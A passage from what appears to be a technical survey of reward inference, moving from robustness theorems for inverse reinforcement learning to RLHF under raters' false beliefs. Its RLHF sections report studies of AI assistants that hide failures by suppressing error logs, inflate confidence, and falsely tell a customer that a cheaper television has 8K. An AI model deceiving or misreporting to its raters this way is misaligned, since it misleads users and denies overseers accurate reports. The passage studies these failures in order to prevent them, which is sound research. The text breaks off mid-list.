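Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as "nearly orthogonal", although a right angle gives 0.71 by their own formula. An error of 0.5 is still large, because a reward function that ranks all policies equally is exactly 0.5 away from every reward function that ranks some above others. An observer who ignored the actor's behaviour and concluded that the actor had no preference between policies would therefore never be wrong by more than 0.5.

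The STARC distance also limits how much true reward a machine can lose by following the inferred reward. If the machine switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, the loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. The limit is therefore relative to what is at stake for the actor, so misjudging someone who hardly cares about the fish counts as much as misjudging someone who cares about nothing else.

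### Why no error is small enough

The theorem involves three transition functions. P₁ is the one the observer attributes to the actor, P₂ is the one the actor believes in, and P₃ is the one used to calculate the distance. P₃ would normally describe the real world, because a machine would act on the inferred reward there.

A choice model f turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees the policy that f produces from the true reward under P₂, and looks for a reward function that would produce the same policy under P₁. Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust* to this mismatch only if every reward function the observer could find this way is within ε of the true one. They also require any two reward functions that produce the same policy under P₁ to be within ε of each other.

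Their Theorem 5 applies to every choice model in which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged:

Suppose a method infers an agent's values using a model f of how the agent chooses its actions. The method assumes the agent believes its actions have the effects described by P₁, but the agent actually believes P₂. If P₁ and P₂ differ at all, the method is not ε-robust to this error for any ε below 0.5, meaning that the inferred values are not guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true ones. This holds for any discount factor and any description of effects P₃ used to measure that distance.

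If the observer gets even one probability wrong by one part in a million, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. Assuming that the actor wants nothing gives a guarantee at least as good.

The theorem covers optimal choice, softmax choice and maximum causal entropy, because in all three the actor responds only to average rewards. It doesn't cover an actor who dislikes gambling for its own sake, since a gamble between +100 and −100 would discourage that person from throwing the powder.

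The proof relies on preferences like the one about the banks. It uses an action whose effects differ between two transition functions. The action's reward, H, averages zero under the first function but not under the second, and every other reward is zero. Under the first, H and its reverse, −H, lead to the same behaviour, since neither gives the actor a reason to do anything. Under the second, they rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, and any single answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

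Since P₁ and P₂ differ, P₃ must differ from at least one of them. If P₃ differs from P₂, actors with opposite preferences about real-world outcomes can behave identically. If P₃ differs from P₁, the observer's model contains opposite explanations for the same behaviour, and an algorithm could return either.

When P₃ differs from P₂, the inference can fail even if the observer makes no mistake. Suppose the actor believes the wind is perfectly even, but the real chance of the east bank is 0.51, and the warden knows both facts. She still can't tell from the actor's behaviour whether a helper should throw powder in the real wind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a more general version of this result. If an algorithm learns a reward function under one transition function and a machine uses it under another that differs in enough states,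 the behaviour places essentially no constraint on how the learned reward ranks policies in the new environment.

The proof works for an H of any size, because the STARC distance ignores scale. If the actor has no other reason to throw the powder or not, even a tiny preference between the banks decides whether throwing is better once the wind is uneven. A hidden preference needs to be large only if it has to outweigh another reason. Suppose the actor also has an ordinary reason to throw, worth 1. If the observer's probability is off by e, a hidden preference of ±H changes the value of throwing by 2eH.

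| Error in the probability | Hidden preference needed to outweigh a reason worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than ±5 |
| 0.01 | More than ±50 |
| 0.001 | More than ±500 |

Better knowledge of the wind therefore helps when actors also have ordinary reasons, because the better we know the wind, the more extreme a hidden preference must be to outweigh those reasons. The theorem doesn't establish how common such preferences are.

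Skalse and Abate also give a less extreme example in which the mismatch is large. An actor moves around a grid by pressing "up", "down", "left" or "right". On a dry floor, each button does what it says. On a slippery floor, the actor moves either straight ahead or diagonally to one side or the other, with equal chance. The edges wrap around, so every move is always possible. Two reward functions can then be identical on the slippery floor and opposite on the dry one, as with these rewards:

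| Direction in which the actor ends up moving | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 0 | +3 |
| Straight left | −3 | +3 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, pressing "right" earns an average of 1 under either reward function, and pressing "left" earns −1. On the dry floor, pressing "right" earns 3 under A and −3 under B. An observer who has watched the actor only on the slippery floor can't know which way the actor would want to go on the dry one.

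Theorem 4 in the same paper gives the same result for the discount factor γ. Suppose someone can go home directly or by way of a café, and we add 90 to the reward for going to the café and subtract 100 from the reward for walking home from there. At γ = 0.9, the value of the detour changes by 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so behaviour stays the same. At γ = 0.91, it changes by −1, and scaling up both amounts in proportion would make that change arbitrarily large. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal.

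Errors about β are as harmless here as they were with a single outcome. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that a softmax observer who is wrong only about β still infers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly.

### A guarantee that some compatible reward is close

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function that would make the actor's policy optimal. An algorithm usually has to estimate the policy and the transition function from samples, so the set it calculates differs from the true one. Metelli and colleagues prove that for every reward function r in the true set, the estimated set contains some r̂ for which:

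|r − r̂| ≤ (error from the policy) + γ · |Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) · V(s′)|

P̂ is the estimated transition function, and V(s′) is the value of the next state under r. The part due to the policy disappears if the algorithm has correctly identified at least one action the actor takes in each state. A similar bound holds in the other direction, from the estimated set to the true one.

If no reward is larger than 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, no state can be worth more than 10. If the estimated transition probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 but the true ones are both 0.50, the total error is 0.02. The part of the reward error due to transitions is then at most 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18, and halving the error in the probabilities halves this limit.

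A small adjustment to the reward can make up for a small error in the probabilities. Suppose an action can lead to two states, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. Increasing the probability of the better state from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the action's Q-value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. Lowering the action's immediate reward by 0.09 cancels the increase, so the same policy remains optimal.

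For actors who plan far ahead, the bound is much less informative. At γ = 0.99, states can be worth up to 100, and the same error of 0.02 gives a limit of 1.98. Even without the bound, two rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

The two theorems are consistent. Metelli and colleagues show that at least one reward function compatible with the behaviour is close to the true one, and Skalse and Abate show that others can be far from it. Suppose an actor values the east bank at +100 and the west at −100, and believes the wind is equally likely to carry powder to either. The observer mistakenly thinks the actor believes the chances are 0.51 for east and 0.49 for west. The observer can tell from the behaviour that throwing powder is worth nothing to the actor on average, so the compatible rewards x (east) and y (west) are those for which 0.51x + 0.49y = 0. These include +98 and −102,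 which are each only 2 away from the true values, but also −98 and +102, which nearly reverse them. The algorithm's tie-breaking rule determines which pair the observer infers.

Metelli and colleagues study reward functions that depend only on the state and the action, so these functions can't represent a preference between the banks. The sets that they study still contain many very different reward functions. To use an inferred reward in a new environment, they therefore assume that every reward function compatible with the actor's behaviour in the old environment is also compatible with what the actor would do in the new one. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting, but it excludes the problem that Theorem 5 describes. The preferences for east and west are both compatible with behaviour in an even wind, but only one of them is compatible with any given behaviour at 0.51.

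Their algorithm can also reduce its error by collecting more samples, and halving the error takes about four times as many. This works because the actor knows the real transition function and the algorithm is estimating the same one. If the actor has false beliefs about that function, more samples from the real world don't bring the algorithm's estimate closer to those beliefs.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly separates the sources of error, comparing a "modular" method, which infers the reward before planning with it, with a "coupled" one, which does both at once. The methods handle some errors differently, but in both, an error in the original environment's transition function changes the recovered reward. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to the error, though planning over many steps can magnify it by up to 1/(1 − γ), or ten times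 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Even with better algorithms for transferring rewards, the original transition function therefore still needs to be right.

### When one answer fits best

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human choice has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They showed that an adversary can construct a small bias in behaviour that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst case, because real people's biases aren't chosen to maximize the error. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model.

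Their main assumption is *strong log-concavity*. If we graph how well each possible reward explains the behaviour, measured by the logarithm of the behaviour's probability, this means the graph is a hill with a single peak that curves downwards everywhere at no less than some fixed rate. A small change in the model's predictions can then move the peak only a short way, whereas it could move the peak of a nearly flat hill a long way.

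The stream example has hills of both kinds. Suppose β = 3 and the actor uses the powder on about 65% of visits. A change of one percentage point in that frequency then moves the inferred value by about 0.02 if the attributed effect is 0.6, and by about 1.5 if it is 0.01. For the preference about the banks in an even wind, the hill is flat, because a preference of ±100 fits the behaviour exactly as well as ±1,000 or no preference at all. The assumption therefore excludes the cases that Theorem 5 depends on.

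Hong and colleagues tested their conclusions on discrete and continuous control tasks, using simulated and human data. Better models of the human generally led to better inferred rewards, which supported the more hopeful conclusion. Skalse and Abate, in their longer 2024 paper, cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021). It found that wrong models of choice could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

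Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of the theory by Hong and colleagues:

- It measures the straight-line distance between reward functions, which can be tiny for opposite preferences and huge for equivalent ones.
- It assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases.
- It leaves open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical problems.

The second criticism seems the most serious for an observer who wants to learn someone's values, because the ambiguity remains even with perfect data. But an algorithm with a suitable prior can still have a unique best answer. With a Gaussian prior on every reward, for example, it would infer no preference between the banks, and a small error about the wind would hardly change that answer. The answer would be right for most people who throw powder, but badly wrong for anyone who cared which bank it landed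 on.

Theorem 5 shows that the inferred values aren't guaranteed to be close to the truth, and a single counterexample is enough to prove that. The experiments tested particular tasks and particular kinds of error. Improving a model of someone's beliefs is probably still worthwhile in many ordinary cases.

### Algorithms that allow for a mismatch

If some error about effects is unavoidable, an algorithm could plan for it. Viano and colleagues designed one for learners whose dynamics differ from the expert's. Written out, their bound on the loss from such a mismatch is:

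loss ≤ γ · Rmax · d / (1 − γ)²

Here Rmax is the largest reward, and d is the largest total difference between the learner's and the expert's transition probabilities for any action. With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and d = 0.02, the loss is at most 1.8, compared with a best possible total of 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 198, but no two totals can differ by more than 200, so again the bound rules out almost nothing for long-term plans.

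This bound is compatible with Theorem 5 because it concerns the learner's performance, not whether the learner has found the right reward function. The learner tries to visit each state as often as the expert did. Matching those frequencies, like matching feature totals in Abbeel and Ng's method, earns the learner the same total reward as the expert under any reward function that depends only on the state. The guarantee does not cover other uses of the inferred reward.

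One of their examples shows where the loss comes from. An expert has two buttons. One leads to a good state, worth 1 at every later step, but with probability 0.1 it slips and leads to a bad state, worth −1 at every later step. The other always leads to the bad state. The expert always presses the better button and still ends up in the bad state in 10% of runs. The learner has the same buttons, except that the better one never slips. Because it mistakes the expert's slips for choices, it deliberately presses the wrong button 10% of the time to match the expert's record. At γ = 0.9, this earns a total of 7.2 on average, while always pressing the better button would earn 9.

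The robust algorithm gives the learner an imaginary opponent to blame for the accidents:

1. It starts with a guess at the reward function.
2. It works out how the learner should act if an opponent takes over with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move.
3. It compares the states that the learner and opponent visit between them with the states in the expert's record, and adjusts the reward to bring the two closer.
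4. It repeats the second and third steps until the reward settles, and then discards the opponent and keeps the learner's policy.

With α = 0.9 in the example, the opponent makes the wrong move 10% of the time. This accounts for all the expert's slips, so the learner can press the better button every time, and the loss disappears.

Viano and colleagues tested the robust algorithm on four grid worlds with simple rewards and a fifth with a more complicated one. Up to 20% of moves were random in the expert's world, and up to 10% in the learner's. As the difference between the two worlds grew, standard maximum causal entropy IRL performed steadily worse, while the robust version stayed much closer to the performance of a learner that knew the true reward. A robust version for continuous movement also beat its standard counterpart. When the two worlds were nearly the same, the robust algorithm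 sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it allowed for a larger difference than there was.

These results are encouraging, but the main comparison used the best of several values of α, and someone applying the method would have to choose α without knowing which value works best. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to half of a rough estimate of d. Setting 1 − α too low makes performance decline with the mismatch much as it does for standard IRL, while setting it too high reduces performance slightly.

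The mismatches in the grid worlds also came from random moves, which an opponent who occasionally interferes can imitate well. The observer on the footpath, however, has the direction of the powder's effect wrong. This observer thinks that treated fish die with probability 0.9 when the real figure is 0.1, so d is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The suggested rule would give the opponent control 80% of the time, and the learner would plan almost entirely for sabotage. The method suits only an observer who knows roughly what an action does.

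### Limiting what the actor might want

The worst case in Theorem 5 requires unusual preferences, and an observer can rule some of these out in advance, as Skalse and Abate suggest. A single bad pair of reward functions is enough to violate their definition of robustness, so excluding such pairs may restore a guarantee. However, the true reward function must still be among those that remain.

The simplest restriction is to cap the size of the rewards. If no reward can be larger than 1 in either direction, the rewards for the two banks differ by at most 2, so an error of 0.01 about the wind changes the value of throwing by at most 0.02. That is small next to a reason worth 1, but it can still decide the choice of someone who is otherwise almost indifferent. A cap limits how much reward a mistake can lose, but it does not restore the guarantee that Theorem 5 rules out. The cap also has to be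 high enough for whatever the actor wants most. For a parent comparing car seats, it would have to cover both a few pounds and a child's life, and a cap that high leaves plenty of room for hidden preferences about smaller things.

The observer could instead assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. This rules out preferences between the results of the same action, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that its strong result about transfer relies on allowing such preferences. But potential-based shaping can still hide a preference. The amount of reward it moves depends on P, so a small error in the probabilities makes the cancellation slightly wrong. If the total error is 0.02, γ is 0.9 and the shaping moves at most 10, the value of an action changes by at most 0.18, the same limit as in the example for Metelli and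 colleagues. If there is no cap on how much the shaping moves, there is again no limit on the change in value.

An even stricter assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. If the actor simply likes having powder on the east bank, the actor will show this preference whenever there is another way to get it there, such as carrying it across a bridge. Viano and colleagues make this assumption because the best action for reaching a goal changes with the dynamics, so a learner shouldn't value the action itself.

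The assumption fits people badly when they care about how something happens. An angler may not mind fish dying of old age but refuse to poison them, although the fish end up dead either way. A designer could treat "dead of old age" and "dead by poison" as separate states. However, if the designer does this for everything the actor might care about, the reward can again depend on how each action turns out, and the original ambiguity returns.

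An observer can treat some reward functions as less likely than others without ruling any out completely. Skalse and Abate describe how this could give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Suppose that the actor's true reward function is probably simple and that the algorithm looks for simple ones. If the choice model is robust within the set of simple reward functions, the algorithm's answer will probably be close to the truth. But it is hard to show that people's values are simple in the relevant sense. When the true reward function lies outside the set, the algorithm still finds some explanation inside it, as happened with the robot arm that could represent distance from a laptop but not distance from a person's body.

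Watching the actor in several environments helps narrow the possibilities without excluding as many in advance. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines this approach with bounded rewards that depend only on the state and the action, and allows for experts who fall short of optimal behaviour. If the expert's total reward is within ε of the optimum for every reward function under consideration, the shortfall adds at most 2Kε to the algorithm's error with K environments, measured as lost reward in those environments. For example, a shortfall of 0.1 with two environments adds at most 0.4.

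An actor with slightly false beliefs is one kind of imperfect expert, so under these restrictions a small error about effects can have only limited influence on the result. But more demonstrations will not reduce the extra 0.4, because the actor would repeat the same mistake in all of them.

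## Learning preferences from people's ratings of AI behaviour

People can teach an AI system what they want by reading two answers and saying which is better, without demonstrating anything. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) does this in three steps. People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm fits a reward model that predicts their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The second step infers values from actions, with the rater as the actor and the learning algorithm as the observer.

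The usual model of the rater is softmax choice between two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B))))

G(A), the *return*, is the total reward of everything the AI did in A. If raters follow this formula and see everything the AI did, their choices reveal more about their preferences than most behaviour does. The log-odds of each choice give the difference between two returns, so enough comparisons determine all the returns up to a shared additive constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

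Raters rarely know exactly what the AI did or what its answer will lead to, so they can rate only what they believe or expect. The formula, however, treats their ratings as judgments of what really happened.

### A confident answer and a cautious one

Suppose people ask an AI assistant to fix a program that keeps crashing, and raters compare two kinds of answer. The raters care only about whether the fix works. A working fix is worth 1 to them, and their β is 5.

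| | Success rate that raters expect | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 90% | 40% |
| Cautious answer | 60% | 60% |

To the raters, the confident answer is better by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The log-odds of preferring it are 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so they prefer it 82% of the time. If they knew the real rates, the difference would be −0.2, and they would prefer the confident answer only 27% of the time.

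A learner that assumes the raters know the real rates has to explain why they keep choosing the answer that fails more often. It can do this by giving the confident tone a value of its own, c:

5 × (0.4 − 0.6 + c) = 1.5, so c = 0.5

The learner infers that raters value a confident tone half as much as a working fix. An AI system trained on these values would choose a confident answer that works 11% of the time (0.11 + 0.5 = 0.61) over a cautious one that works 60% of the time (0.60). A learner that can't represent tone does even worse. By the ratio formula, it infers that a working fix is worth 0.3/(−0.2) = −1.5, which would mean that raters prefer fixes that fail.

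Real reward models usually score the text of an answer without listing success and tone separately, so the same mistake shows up only as higher scores for answers that sound confident.

### When raters see only part of what the AI did

By 2024, AI assistants could browse the web and run commands, and the people rating them often didn't see that work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns under these conditions. Their rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events s produced it. The rater then judges the observation by its average return under that belief:

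G_B(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Standard RLHF ignores B. It learns how good events look to the rater, and trains the AI to make them look good.

In one example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then a toolkit called CUDA. It can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −1 and a hidden failure at −4. If the rater thinks such a log means a hidden failure with probability p, its expected value is −4p. The log looks better than a visible failure whenever p is below 25%, so raters who think hidden failures are rare end up rewarding them.

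In a second example, the assistant installs a software package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The assistant can switch on a detailed log, but the rater dislikes reading it. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, their ratings push the assistant towards using the detailed log anyway. A rater who is too trusting rewards the assistant for skipping the installation, because without the detailed log, a skipped installation looks the same as a successful one.

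Lang and colleagues give names to the two kinds of failure, both measured against the policy that is really best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the AI makes the rater overestimate its work by more on average, and looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification*: the AI makes the rater underestimate its work by less on average, but does worse work as a result. Their everyday example is a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting proving how much got done last week, which leaves no time to plan the next one.

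Their main theorem says that if the policy RLHF prefers is not really the best one, and the best one is not among those RLHF prefers, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is a simple piece of bookkeeping:

apparent return = real return + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy looks better than the best policy but is really worse, the rater must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It does not describe the AI's intentions, since training reinforces whatever raises the ratings.

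Raters have made this kind of mistake in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave good ratings to the wrong behaviour. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking that the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

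A rater could avoid the problem by knowing how the AI tends to behave. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the AI's exact policy and the real dynamics would give ratings that were right on average, even without seeing anything the AI did. In the debugging example, such a rater would know that confident answers work 40% of the time. Lang and colleagues call such a rater unrealistic, and training also keeps changing the policy the rater would need to know.

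### Using the raters' beliefs

Suppose instead that the learner knows exactly what the raters believe. It can then put B into the choice formula and look for returns that fit the ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings still leave an *ambiguity*, which consists of every change to the returns that averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. (The change must also be one that some reward function could produce.)

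The CUDA example has such an ambiguity, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values that log at 1. The two kinds of success could be worth 1 each, or −9 without suppression and +11 with it. Both pairs average 1, so the difference cancels, as the preferences about the two river banks did in an even wind. A learner that settled on −9 and +11 would train the assistant to suppress errors, even though it had made no mistake about the rater. The example with the detailed log has no ambiguity, so the ratings determine the returns up to a constant.

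Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew, using two settings for each. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while the version that used the rater's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity explains the failure in the fourth. One of the three successes also involved ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. These simulations are a useful check on the theory, but they don't test the method on real raters.

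They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's Theorem 5, whose proof relies on hidden preferences that can't exist without the ambiguity. The constant of proportionality can still be large if the rater's beliefs barely distinguish two possibilities.

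Nobody could write down a real rater's probability for every sequence of events that might have produced a log file, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. The true return is again a weighted sum of feature strengths. The rating is a sum with the same weights, but it uses the strengths the rater believes are present instead of the actual ones.

One of their examples involves a child, Alice, who rates four stories:

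| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

From stories 2 and 4, the learner can work out that a non-linear plot is worth +2 to her and a moral lesson −1. It can then use story 1 to work out that rule-breaking is worth −2, and story 3 to work out that scariness is worth +1. The learner can now predict her rating of any story whose features it knows.

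The method can work even if raters make mistakes. In another example, a reviewer rates code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece of code contains a vulnerability that the reviewer doesn't notice, and none of the others seem to the reviewer to contain one. The learner then can't tell from the ratings how the reviewer feels about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours them fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them. If the reviewer also rates a piece of code with a vulnerability that they do notice, the learner can recover all four values, as long as it knows that the reviewer misreads the first piece.

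Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return. A sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the rater believes are present in the things they rate. To meet this condition, the rater must see every kind of flaw that matters at least sometimes, and in enough different combinations to separate it from other features.

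The ratings of the confident and cautious answers don't meet this condition. Even if the learner is given that raters expect these answers to work 90% and 60% of the time, the ratings show only that 0.3 times the value of success, plus the value of a confident tone, equals 0.3. This would be true whether the raters cared only about success or only about tone. To distinguish these cases, suppose the raters also compare two equally confident answers that they expect to work 90% and 70% of the time, and prefer the first in 73% of cases. Both answers have the same tone, so a success must be worth 1, and the first comparison then shows that tone is worth nothing.

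A learner that doesn't know exactly which features raters have in mind can use a larger belief model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model can. Lang and Forré prove that the larger model gives the right returns if it is also complete. But the extra flexibility can create new ambiguity. In one of their examples, a rater watches a robot hand and a button on a small grid from below, and can't see how far up the grid the hand is. A model that could give opposite values to mirror-image positions was ambiguous, because those values cancelled in everything the rater saw. Requiring mirror-image positions to have equal values removed the ambiguity.

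### Simulating what a rater believes

For real systems, Lang and Forré propose to build the covering model from two versions of a large AI model. One is given everything that happened, while the other is given what the rater saw and, ideally, represents it with the rater's gaps and misunderstandings. The learner fits a linear formula that predicts the ratings from the second version's internal activity, then applies it to the first version's. If the rater missed a security hole, the formula would be fitted to activity that represents the code as safe, as the rater believed, but applied to activity that represents it as unsafe.

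The difficult part is making the second version share the rater's misunderstandings. If raters go wrong only because they can't see some of the events, hiding those events from the model may be enough. If they also lack expertise, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. A model can write what a mistaken person would write while its internal activity, which their method depends on, still encodes the right answer. The proposal also loses a theoretical guarantee when feedback consists of choices between two options, as most RLHF data does.

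*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the approach based on instructions. It asked language models to play students who hold a particular misconception, and then gave them feedback. A faithful simulation should change its answer more readily when the feedback addresses its own misconception than when it addresses a different one. In all the models tested, the difference was close to zero. The models tended to abandon the assigned belief and solve the problem again, even when told to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The experiment looked at answers, not internal activity, and a simulated rater wouldn't necessarily receive feedback. But it shows that telling a model to hold a false belief may not give it a stable one.

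### Rating answers after seeing their consequences

A learner wouldn't have to model the raters' predictions if the raters didn't have to predict anything. The people who preferred the confident answer could read all of it, and went wrong only about whether the fix would work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the AI's own answer influences such predictions, so training on immediate ratings rewards answers that make people too optimistic. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows raters a simulated outcome first:

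1. A user talks to a chatbot and decides what to do.
2. A simulator works out what happens as a result.
3. A rater compares two such interactions, knowing how each one turned out.
4. The chatbot trains on these ratings in the usual way.

They tried this on three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. The chatbot knew the details of three options, and the user could learn them only by asking. They scored true utility as 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the choice lacked a feature the user required. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid.

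In one scenario, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and had three to choose from. Two had 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the cheapest one had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which gives a utility of 1, compared with 0.77 for the $1,860 one.

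For the training data, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B played both the customer and the rater, with no human raters involved. In the main experiments it also served as the simulator. The next table gives the shopping results for a chatbot based on the much smaller Llama 2 7B and trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Ratings used for training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
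|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction was almost perfect, but customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. Hindsight made average utility positive, though still well below 1.

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people, in 10 scenarios. Each person used one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again.

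| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings make poor training data. People rated the misleading chatbot slightly higher than the more honest one, so training on those ratings alone would not have favoured honesty. The difference between the chatbots showed up once people knew what they had bought.

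This is good evidence that training with hindsight produced a more useful chatbot for this task. The benefit seems to extend a little beyond shopping. On one set of tests for made-up information, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The study is weaker evidence that the method would work with human raters. Participants learned real facts about the products, not simulated ones, and their ratings weren't used for training. Liang and colleagues compared the AI rater with people in 10 other scenarios, each judged by 30 people, and the AI rater agreed with the majority every time. But a rater that agrees with the majority 90% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of matching it in all 10 scenarios.

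### When the simulated consequences are wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't need to be perfect. It can simulate the outcome without using the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. This removes the incentive to mislead the rater about what will happen, but a faulty simulator can still create other bad incentives, because the outcome depends on what the customer buys and the chatbot influences that. If the simulator wrongly assumed that the $1,010 television had 8K, the chatbot could still earn good ratings by steering customers towards it.

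The debugging example shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose each rater sees one simulated outcome per answer before choosing, the simulator is right about the cautious answer, and β is still 5.

| Simulated success rate of the confident answer | How often raters prefer it |
|---|---|
| 40% (correct) | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 90% (the raters' original mistake) | 65% |

Any simulated rate above 60% ranks the two answers in the wrong order. But even a simulator with the same error as the raters produces a smaller majority than the original 82%, because raters now see some of the confident answers fail.

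With a correct simulator, raters prefer the confident answer 40% of the time, rather than the 27% they would if they knew the real rates. A single outcome is partly luck, so the worse answer sometimes works when the better one doesn't. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) similarly argues that training AI agents only on results conflates what happened with whether the agent could have anticipated it. Averaging many ratings removes much of the luck, but someone who rates a single piece of advice may blame a sensible adviser for bad luck.

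*RLHS* tested a less accurate simulator by replacing the 70B model with the chatbot's own model. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. That is encouraging, but checking whether a television has a certain feature is much easier than predicting how a course will affect someone's career. The paper's theorem assumes that the simulated outcomes are right and limits only the error from stopping the simulation after N steps. This limit shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

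Research suggests that simulator errors can be hard to notice. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested language models as simulators of the environments in which AI agents act. The models often gave the agent the right feedback while getting the underlying state wrong. When DeepSeek-V3.2 got the state wrong, its feedback was still right in 58% to 87% of cases, depending on the test condition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was at most 29%. A rater who saw only the feedback could not spot these errors. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a research roadmap for recommender systems, warns that small errors about how users respond can build up over repeated interactions and give a misleading picture of users' long-term welfare. Neither paper tested hindsight ratings, but both concern the kind of simulation that longer-term advice would need.

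Using real outcomes removes the need for a simulator. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains language models to forecast events and scores them by what happened, using information unavailable at the time of the forecast. For the crashing program, a company could run both fixes before asking for ratings. For advice about a career or an illness, it might have to wait years. Even then, it would see the outcome of only the advice the person followed, and comparing two answers requires the outcomes of both.

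## Language models as observers and as the observed

Most of the algorithms so far need someone to write down what each action does before they can infer anything. A language model has read about weedkillers, restaurants and head colds, so it can supply much of that knowledge itself. Chen and colleagues used one to think of alternatives to sharing a burrito. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, give it more of the work. Their method, LAIP, has four steps:

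1. The language model lists hypotheses about what the actor wants and gives each a prior probability.
2. It receives the actor's situation, including what the actor can see, and reasons about the choice from the actor's point of view.
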